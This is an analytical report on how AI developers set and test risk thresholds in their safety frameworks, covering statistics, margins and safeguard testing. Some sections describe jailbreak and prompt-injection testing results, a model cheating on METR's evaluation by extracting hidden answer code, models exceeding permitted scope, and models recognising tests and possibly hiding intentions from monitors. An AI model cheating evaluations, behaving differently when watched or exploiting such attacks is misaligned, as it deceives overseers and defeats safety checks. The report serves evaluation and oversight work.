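Meta's framework of February 2025 also defines its threshold in words, as whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This is a demanding test, since a model might greatly help an attacker but not meet it because the attacker had another way to succeed. xAI's framework of August 2025 does set a number, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. That is a safeguard threshold, so it can't be ranked against the capability thresholds in the table. It is also too lax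 for catastrophic risks, for the same reason as China's 95% refusal mark.

Numbers are rare partly because companies have tried them and found them hard to defend. Anthropic's first policy set a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company removed it in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise margin.

A comparison of capability thresholds also leaves out what happens after a model crosses one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". For biological and chemical misuse, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first ones it deployed for this purpose. An outsider with access to both the original and current filters could test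 them side by side, although the promise doesn't set a numerical standard.

### What surveys of the frameworks found

METR's December 2025 survey covered 12 published policies. According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, nine had capability thresholds, nine specified how often to test, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. All 12 described some way of holding the company to account. These counts show which elements are common, but they don't distinguish vague thresholds from exact ones.

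*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gave a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best practice found at any peer on every criterion.

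| Area | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation, where a developer that combined the companies' best practices would score only 39%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A developer will therefore learn little from its peers about choosing a risk limit, but it can learn much more about governance. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk, although the median company scored zero. Seven companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors.

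The scores measure whether a commitment appears in a document, not its quality or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Three of the scorers, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, had also helped write the risk management framework that supplied the criteria. Anthropic's score of 34% is for a policy it has since replaced.

The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, covers much more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition with 33 indicators in six areas. In the summer 2025 edition, no company received an overall grade above C+. A developer can use such an index to decide which peers to examine more closely, but an overall grade gives almost no guidance on where to set a particular threshold. The Frontier Model Forum has described the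 common elements of frameworks without scoring them, so its work is more useful for choosing a structure than for judging strictness.

### The same cyber ability and two responses in April 2026

Two releases in April 2026 show how far a company's conduct can differ from what its framework suggests. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both models could sometimes complete the 32-step network attack.

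OpenAI's framework had a cyber threshold, and the company classified GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards, started a trusted-access programme and published its test results. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold. In an earlier version, Anthropic had said that cyber capabilities could pose serious risks but that neither the threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet, and it dropped the category in the February rewrite. Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities therefore triggered nothing under the policy, although Anterola and colleagues judge that the model met OpenAI's definition of "High". Mythos Preview completed the network attack at least as often as GPT-5.5, solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking challenges, and produced five new exploits, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6.

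Anterola and colleagues present this as a case where one company had a working commitment and the other did not. That is right about the documents but incomplete about the precautions. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, for defensive security work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Restricting access this way is a stronger precaution than releasing a model to the public with safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

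Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted in March what it would do with such a model, and its policy would have allowed it to release Mythos Preview to everyone. California's penalties would have helped little, because they apply to developers that break their own frameworks. The network-attack trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

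When a developer compares itself with peers, it should record their written thresholds and their actual precautions separately. Anthropic's written policy put it at the bottom of the range for cyber risk that month, and version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold, but its precautions put it near the top. A developer that looked only at the written policy might conclude that releasing such a model publicly was normal, while one that looked only at the precautions might conclude that it didn't need a threshold.

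### Translating the wording into a common unit

Frameworks often describe the same danger in terms that can't be ranked directly. OpenAI's "High" cyber level depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model that only ten vetted laboratories could use might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

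One common unit for comparison is expected harm per year under a stated release condition, estimated with a risk model. It accounts for who has access, but most of its inputs are currently guesses. A shared test, such as the 32-step network attack, is easier to check but does not account for access. For safeguards, the natural unit is the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, provided every company uses the same questions and allows attackers the same effort. It is sensible to use a shared test where one exists and state the release condition beside it.

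Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set their lower thresholds for biological and chemical weapons at meaningful help to people with modest skills or resources. Anterola and colleagues think this makes agreement at that level easier to reach, but they warn that the thresholds are similar only in wording. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower threshold.

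A literal translation of the upper threshold can be very misleading. In April, Anthropic's wording covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams make weapons capable of far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this covered many existing models, but said that reading did not match the risk it cared about. In May, it changed the wording to cover models that can substitute for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could use one to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Another developer relying on the April text would have placed Anthropic's threshold much lower than Anthropic did in practice.

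The translation should also include how much evidence a company needs before it acts. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability even though it said it lacked definitive evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its model Astra met the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. If two companies had identical thresholds, but one responded to the first finding and the other waited for the second, they would have acted 25 days apart.

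### Translating the thresholds for AI research

Automated AI research is the only area where two developers give numbers that can be converted into each other. The concern is that AI systems could speed up AI development until safety work can't keep pace.

OpenAI's threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained "for several months". Anthropic's requires progress at twice the normal rate, which it explains as two years' worth in one year. Anterola and colleagues compare the two by calculating how far each would put AI ahead of its previous trend:

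Extra progress = (pace − 1) × duration

Pace is a multiple of the normal rate. A company that runs at twice the normal rate for 12 months gains (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 months of extra progress. A company that runs at five times the normal rate for three months also gains (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. This holds whether capability grows linearly or exponentially, as long as both companies use the same normal rate.

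The match depends on reading "several months" as three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires 24 months of extra progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. The baselines may also differ, since OpenAI's is 2024 and Anthropic's earlier wording referred to 2018–2024. If progress in 2024 was 1.5 times the 2018–2024 average, OpenAI's threshold would amount to 18 months of extra progress at the older rate, even with "several months" read as three.

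Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's threshold, fivefold progress for at least three months, as a common floor because it takes more advanced capabilities to trigger than Anthropic's. They reason that a company with a stricter rule should be willing to accept a laxer one as a minimum. But the two thresholds aren't interchangeable, even though they involve the same amount of extra progress. A year of progress at three times the normal rate would produce 24 months of extra progress, double the amount at which Anthropic's rule applies, yet it would never trigger the fivefold floor. A floor based on the least demanding wording will generally be triggered later than the strictest developer's own rule, and sometimes not at all.

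A better translation would keep the common unit and drop the fixed pace. The threshold could be 12 months of extra progress within any period of up to 12 months. Progress at twice the usual rate for a year would meet it, as would three times the usual rate for six months or five times for three months.

**The test on Claude Mythos Preview.** Anterola and colleagues applied their floor using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. That 16-point gain works out to about 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they used the slope between two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview's rate was 2.66 times that, well below the floor of five times. To reach the floor, it would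 have needed to gain about 30 points and score 175.

The calculation excludes Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic released it only 61 days before Mythos Preview, and the rule requires at least three months between models. Measured from Opus 4.6, the rate would be 3.29 times the trend.

A rate of 2.66 is still above the doubling in Anthropic's rule. Over 134 days it amounts to about 7.3 months of extra progress, and at the same pace the extra progress would reach 12 months less than three months later. This doesn't show that Anthropic's threshold had been crossed, because the policy also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the speed-up. Even so, a model can pass the common floor comfortably while there is serious doubt about whether its developer's own threshold has been crossed.

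The figure of 2.66 is uncertain because it rests on scores that Anterola and colleagues read from a published document and describe as imprecise. If each of the four scores could be off by one point, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2.1 to 3.4. The measure is also backward-looking, since Mythos Preview could not have contributed to research before it existed. And if the calculation uses public release dates, a company could lower its measured rate by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits if that happens.

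Anthropic revised its rule in July. The April version compared progress with the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI. The July version requires double that rate and also double the fastest rate the company has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress used to run at 16 points a year and would now have slowed to 8 without AI, but AI keeps it at 16. This meets the April test for doubling because progress is twice what it would have been without AI, but it fails the July test because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic made the change because the threshold should detect a self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady pace may simply continue.

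That reason is coherent, but it means AI can do much of the work without crossing the threshold. Anthropic covers part of this gap with a separate test of whether models could fully replace its researchers. That ability is also hard to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out its previous AI-research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains the newer wording, and a peer should read it alongside the policy.

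### Four rules for placing a target

Once the thresholds are in the same unit, the developer needs a rule for setting its own. For example, five peers might limit the share of dangerous requests their models may answer on the same test to 5%, 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%, while the developer's own risk calculation gives a limit of 0.2%.

| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest common level | 5% | The laxest company sets it |
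| Median | 2% | One company can move it when there are few peers |
| Best observed | 0.5% | It depends on one company, whose promise may be untested |
| Composite of best practices | 0.5%, plus the best testing, auditing and response found at any peer | No company may have done all of it at once |

The lowest common level suits an industry agreement, because every company can sign without tightening anything. Anterola and colleagues intend their floor for such an agreement and expect companies to keep stricter thresholds of their own. The lowest common level achieves nothing as a target for a single company, since by definition every peer already meets it. It can also fall when a laxer company joins the group.

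With so few companies, a change by one can move the median a lot. If the peer at 2% relaxed its limit to 5%, the median would rise from 2% to 5% even if the other four changed nothing. Several companies might also have copied the same early figure, in which case the median would mostly reflect the choice of the company they copied.

The best observed value is useful because lax companies can't drag it down. A developer can also use it to answer the objection that a stricter threshold is impractical, as long as the leading company meets its own. The developer should look for test results that show this before relying on the value, because the leading company's threshold may be only an aspiration.

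A composite target, which combines practices from different companies, is harder to meet. Stelling and colleagues calculated a composite score of 54%, three times the median, and consider higher scores feasible within current constraints. That seems likely for governance, where a company can both hire a risk officer and use internal auditors. It is less certain for technical safeguards. A small company may not be able to afford one peer's monitoring and another's security at the same time, and two filters together may block too many legitimate users.

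None of these rules works when all the peers are lax. In the example, even the best observed value allows two and a half times as many dangerous answers as the developer's risk calculation does. A developer should therefore be willing to tighten its target after comparing it with its peers' targets, but should never loosen it beyond the legal minimum or the value from its own risk calculation. If that calculation had given 1%, the developer should still consider 0.5%, since a peer has shown, at least on paper, that it is possible.

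Anthropic's policy includes a version of the reasoning from the case of the tugboats without radios. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, it promises to make "a significant effort" to match or exceed that safeguard. It does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

Another of Anthropic's commitments is firmer but easier to avoid. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a model past the AI-research threshold, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own models if necessary. The commitment doesn't apply if even one of these competitors is careless, or is too secretive for Anthropic to have strong evidence about it. Anthropic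 also promises to require a strong safety case, and to delay if it can't make one, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In a close race with one careless competitor, neither promise would require Anthropic to delay, although it says it would still strongly consider pausing.

Agreed minimum standards would reduce this problem. OpenAI has called for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Until such baselines exist, a company that justifies its own practice by pointing to its peers is relying on each of them to have calculated the risk properly.

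### Adjusting for size, weights, sector and jurisdiction

A small company might reasonably ask for a lighter burden than OpenAI or Google. It should have less paperwork but meet the same level of safety, because a terrorist who needs one dangerous answer gains just as much from a small company's model as from a large one's. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work and letting one analysis cover a broad category of models.

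Developers that release downloadable weights should tighten any threshold they borrow from a company that keeps them private. Under Anterola and colleagues' assumptions, a model with downloadable weights adds twice as much cyber harm as the same model under public access, and about 3.5 times as much as under public access with safety filters. If a peer with filters acts when its model would add $7 billion of harm a year, an equally cautious developer of downloadable models should act when its model would add only about $2 billion behind the same filters, because releasing the weights would raise that to about $7 billion. The multipliers are guesses, so the exact figure matters less than the conclusion that the threshold should be tighter.

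The right comparison also depends on who uses the model and for what. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters and relies on access controls for them. A developer that sells only to vetted biology laboratories would learn little by comparing its refusal rate with a public chatbot's, because its customers may have good reasons to ask dangerous questions. It should compare how often each company's vetting admits someone it shouldn't. For a model that helps run a power grid, the reliability limits that grid operators already follow are probably a better comparison than any AI developer's framework.

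Differences in law can make a company look more ambitious than it is. If a company that signed the EU Code has measurable tiers for manipulation, it is doing what it committed to by signing. Another signatory that matches those tiers isn't going beyond its own obligations.

### Testing ambition against the past, peers and science

Finance already has a procedure for justifying a target. The interest rate on a sustainability-linked bond usually rises if the borrower misses a stated environmental or social target, so investors want to know that the target isn't too easy. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body for bond markets, first published principles for these bonds in 2020 and has revised them several times. It asks borrowers to test a target against their own past performance (with at least three years of measurements where feasible), their peers, and outside science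 such as an emissions pathway. Whether or not the bonds have changed borrowers' conduct, the three tests are useful because each can catch a weak target that another would miss.

Comparing a target only with the median peer can make a weak target look ambitious. Suppose the developer in the earlier example proposes a limit of 0.7% on dangerous answers. That is much stricter than the median peer's 2%, but looser than the best peer's 0.5% and the 0.2% from the developer's risk calculation. If the developer's last three models scored 3%, 1.5% and 0.8% on the same test, the rate has roughly halved with each model, and the next would reach about 0.4% without extra effort. A 0.7% target would therefore let the company's progress slow.

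Comparing a target with the company's past performance can make a weak target look strong, since a filter that started out poor can improve tenfold and still be poor. Checking the target against outside science should catch this, but AI has nothing as settled as an emissions pathway. The nearest substitute is a threshold derived from a risk model and reviewed by people outside the company.

A developer can also set a target based on what outsiders have achieved. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February 2026 and due by 1 January 2027, to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical filters. The method had to perform at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic reported reaching the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system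 with bounties that ran from April to September. The date and external reference point make this goal much easier to judge than a promise to improve testing. But Anthropic both ran the bounty and made the comparison, and a poorly paid bounty that attracted few skilled people would have made the goal easier to reach.

The written justification should list the peers, the version of each framework, the common unit, the placement rule and the result of each ambition test, including any that the target failed. A company may have good reasons to be less strict than its best peer, such as having a less capable model or customers for whom the peer's measure would not work. The case for a less strict target is the easiest part of the argument to abuse, so people with authority over the product team should make the decision. Anthropic has a comparable rule. Its chief executive and the officer responsible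 for the policy normally approve its risk reports. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

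## Measuring whether a model is over the line

A developer that has set a threshold needs a test to tell whether a model has crossed it. The result can be wrong by chance or because of how the testers set up the test. Running enough trials reduces the role of chance. Fixing the test conditions in advance stops a developer from looking at the results and then choosing the set-up in which its model appears safest.

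### Conditions to fix before testing

The threshold should name the exact task set and the harness, which is the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps, not just the benchmark. On CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, the best published result on the full set was about 20%, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset with OpenAI's own harness, according to Anterola and colleagues. The models, tasks and tools all differed, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the harness contributed.

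Careful changes to a test can also change the results. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set and switched to different testing software in January, its estimates for the 14 models it re-tested changed somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier margins of error. A developer that changes its testing software should run an old model on both versions before comparing new results with old ones.

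The computing budget belongs in the threshold too, as the network attack showed, and should be at least what a serious attacker could afford.

Evaluators need to test a model's capabilities with its safeguards off, because a filter can hide an ability that someone who stole the weights could still use. When they test the safeguards themselves, they need to use the version that customers will get. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering).

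The developer should also settle who runs the test and what they may publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. A contract with an outside tester should at least guarantee the tester's right to say publicly whether the model crossed the threshold.

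### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model answers fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no answers in n independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 trials with no answers support the claim at 95% confidence. For any rate p, the number of trials needed at that confidence level is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

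| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The developer has to choose between the last two columns before it starts testing. If it plans 59 trials, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 93, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

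A small number of trials gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds in none of ten trials, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). If it succeeds in two of ten, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

A reported rate of zero means little without the number of trials. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. If the test had 20 cases, Astra's true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 300 cases, the upper limit would be 1%. Twenty cases would be enough to show an improvement on 48%, but not to show that Astra meets a 1% threshold.

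A developer also has to specify whether its threshold limits the observed rate or the true rate. The developer that promised no more than one dangerous answer in 1,000 saw three. That observed rate is over the limit, but the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, which includes the 0.1% limit. A model exactly at the limit would fail three or more times in about 8% of such tests. The three failures therefore suggest, but don't quite establish, that the model's true rate is over the limit.

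All these figures depend on the trials being independent. Ten attempts at each of six questions make 60 attempts, but a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again. If it always gave the same result on the same question, the 60 attempts would count as only six, and a clean record would rule out only rates above 39%. The same caution applies to a test by the start-up Gray Swan, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to score well in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, which presumably means Gray Swan ran each scenario several times. A clean record on 25 independent trials would rule out only rates above 11%.

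### A trigger that allows for luck

Anterola and colleagues propose a network-attack trigger that fires when the lower end of the exact confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. A single success always meets this condition, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed. The lower end is 0.25% after one success in ten trials and 0.0025% after one in 1,000. The rule therefore doesn't give the protection against a single noisy result that they intended.

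Acting on a single completion may still be right, because one success proves that the ability exists. But whether the rule is triggered depends heavily on the number of trials. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of triggering it in ten trials and a 63% chance in 100. A much more capable model, which succeeds 10% of the time, would still fail all ten trials about a third of the time. Anterola and colleagues are therefore right to insist that developers fix the number of trials beforehand.

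To guard against lucky successes, the rule needs to compare the model's success rate with a threshold above zero. For example, it could trigger when the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is above 5%, which takes at least three successes in ten trials. A model with a true success rate of 5% would succeed at least twice in ten trials about 9% of the time, but at least three times only about 1% of the time.

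This protection against false alarms makes the rule more likely to miss a model that is over the line. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach three successes in ten trials only 32% of the time, so the rule would usually miss it. With 50 trials, the rule requires six successes, and the same model would trigger it about 95% of the time. A developer that wants protection from false alarms should run more trials rather than accept more missed detections.

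A rule based on the lower bound also puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous. A more cautious rule would treat the model as over the line until the upper bound falls below 5%, which takes at least 59 trials. The developer can combine the two rules by passing the model if the whole interval is below the line and failing it if the whole interval is above. If the interval includes the line, the developer applies the safeguards while it runs more trials.

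Running more trials to narrow an estimate isn't always possible. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's threshold for AI research involves a doubling, which lies inside that interval. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. The policy measures the doubling against a somewhat different baseline and sets other conditions, so the interval alone can't show whether the threshold has been crossed. Because nobody can rerun the past year to narrow the interval, the policy's wording has to determine whether an estimate this uncertain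 counts as crossing the threshold.

### Testing safeguards against people who search

A random sample of dangerous requests shows how often a safeguard fails on average, but an attacker needs only one failure and can keep trying. If a model answers 5% of these requests, someone who makes 59 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one answer.

Even a precise average can hide individual jailbreaks that succeed. Anthropic tested its filters on 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported that they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Business Standard. With so many prompts, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point. But about 440 of the prompts still worked, and an attacker could reuse any of them.

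That 4.4% would have met xAI's old limit of under 5% of answers. The limit applied to an internal set of biology and chemistry questions and was still in the framework xAI (2025) published in December. The current framework (xAI, 2026), in effect since 30 June, no longer includes it. It refers to risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins" but gives no values, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets them. The Future of Life Institute had fairly criticised the old limit because xAI hadn't tied it to any threat scenario or safeguard, but xAI could have responded by explaining or tightening the limit.

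In April 2026, xAI (2026) reported that its model Grok 4.20 broke the rules on a fraction of 0.00 of harmful requests, and 0.01 to 0.02 when users tried jailbreaks. A later model, Grok 4.5, did badly when testers searched for weaknesses. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the security non-profit combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, then ran them against four models. FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology.

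| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If each attack counts once, an expert-guided attack was about 26 times as likely to work as a random one on Gemini, and about 12 times as likely on Grok. A tester who used only random attacks would have thought both models much safer than they were.

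The cost of finding a jailbreak is a useful unit for a safeguard threshold because a developer can compare it with what an attacker could spend. For example, a developer might require that skilled testers spend $100,000 (an invented figure) without finding a universal jailbreak. Even if the testers found none, the result would give only a lower bound on the cost. FAR.AI's search on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended without success, but it used what FAR.AI calls a basic set of attacks, and a new technique might work immediately.

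FAR.AI also ran the same attacks under the same conditions on every model. Developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with its predecessor's, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out. That can reveal progress but not whether the safeguards are good enough.

The threshold should also specify how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan measures how often malicious instructions hidden in a document or web page take over a model within 15 attacks. The rates in iAfrica's report range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. If each attack independently had a 17% chance of success, at least one in 15 would succeed about 94% of the time. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a test that stops after one refusal will make them look stronger than they are.

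### Rating the jailbreaks that testers find

A count of jailbreaks gives a harmless trick the same weight as a serious breach. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, covers only cyber misuse and gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
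|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | About the same abilities as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

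The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the rating, so a well-known, easy jailbreak that adds no capability stays near the bottom. Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale in July, with four closely matching measures that add up to an initial rating, according to SecurityBrief UK. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on its version before then.

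A developer could use the scale to write a threshold such as "no jailbreak with a capability gain of 3 after 500 hours of expert searching" (again an invented figure). The threshold has to include the search effort because the scale covers only jailbreaks that someone has found.

The baseline also moves as public tools and rival models improve, so the same jailbreak will get a lower score for capability gain even if it helps an attacker just as much as before. That drop suits a team deciding which flaw to fix first, but a threshold based on the score would loosen without anyone changing it. The developer could score each jailbreak twice, once against current tools and once against those available on a fixed date, and base the threshold on the second score.

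### When the test stops measuring the ability

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

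| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the scoring rule. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

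How to score cheating depends on what the threshold is for. Extracting hidden code doesn't show that a model can do a long programming task, but it is evidence of skill at hacking. A developer should record these attempts separately and decide before testing how they count towards each threshold. If reasonable scoring rules put the model on different sides of the line, the developer shouldn't treat the test as a pass.

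Part of the difficulty was that METR's test had few hard tasks left. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take people 16 hours or more, so a few results could change the estimate substantially. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

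METR's November update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and models did less well on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Harder programming tasks would therefore fix only part of the problem for a threshold on automated AI research, because a model could get the top score on a test that a computer can mark and still be poor at choosing what to research.

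Test results can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. xAI's December framework acknowledges that a model may then change its behaviour, intentionally or not. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 299 trials, which would normally support the conclusion that its rate of dangerous answers is below 1%. If it recognised 90% of the trials as tests and always behaved well in those, only about 30 trials would measure its ordinary behaviour, and they would rule out only rates above about 10%.

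Testers can check the chain of thought for signs that a model recognises a test, but a model might recognise one without writing that down. METR is reassured that OpenAI doesn't train its models against their chain of thought, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions. It also warns that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in future models could mean the models have learned to avoid detection. To distinguish that from a real improvement, testers would need deeper access to the developer's internal systems than they usually get before a release. Until they have it, a developer should compare test results with what its monitoring finds in actual use.

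### Sizing the safety margin

A safety margin has to cover the progress that models make between tests and while the developer installs safeguards, as well as measurement error:

Action level = dangerous level − pace × (time between tests + time to install safeguards) − measurement error

Suppose a developer believes that models become dangerous at 200 points on a capability index. It tests every three months, needs another three months to install safeguards, and allows 2 points for measurement error. If models gain 16 points a year, they gain 8 in those six months, so the developer should act at 190. The table repeats this calculation using METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic and both ends of that estimate's interval.

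| Pace | Points gained in six months | Action level |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 8 | 190 |
| 1.5 times | 12 | 186 |
| 1.9 times | 15.2 | 182.8 |
| 2.8 times | 22.4 | 175.6 |

If the developer kept its action level at 190 while the pace rose to 1.9 times, a model just below 190 at one test would reach 200 in about four months, two months before the new safeguards were ready.

Using the upper end of the interval seems prudent, since acting too late is usually worse than acting too early. But the estimated pace could be wrong in either direction. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, while further automation of research could make the estimate too low. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7-fold speed-up Anthropic had reported earlier because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. A developer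 that estimates the pace from its competitors' public models may therefore set its margin too small.

A developer can shrink the margin by testing more often. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, monthly tests would raise the action level in the example to about 188, whereas with yearly tests the developer would have to act at about 160. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year, though it may also run smaller ones when it updates a model. The gap used in the formula should be the longest that could occur, which may be longer than planned, especially if a developer depends on outside testers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all.

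For a measure that grows by doubling, such as the time horizon, the developer divides the dangerous level by the expected growth instead of subtracting. If the dangerous level is 64 hours and horizons double every four months, they grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months, so the action level is about 23 hours before any allowance for error.

That allowance can be large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing by 2.3 as well would lower the action level to about 10 hours.

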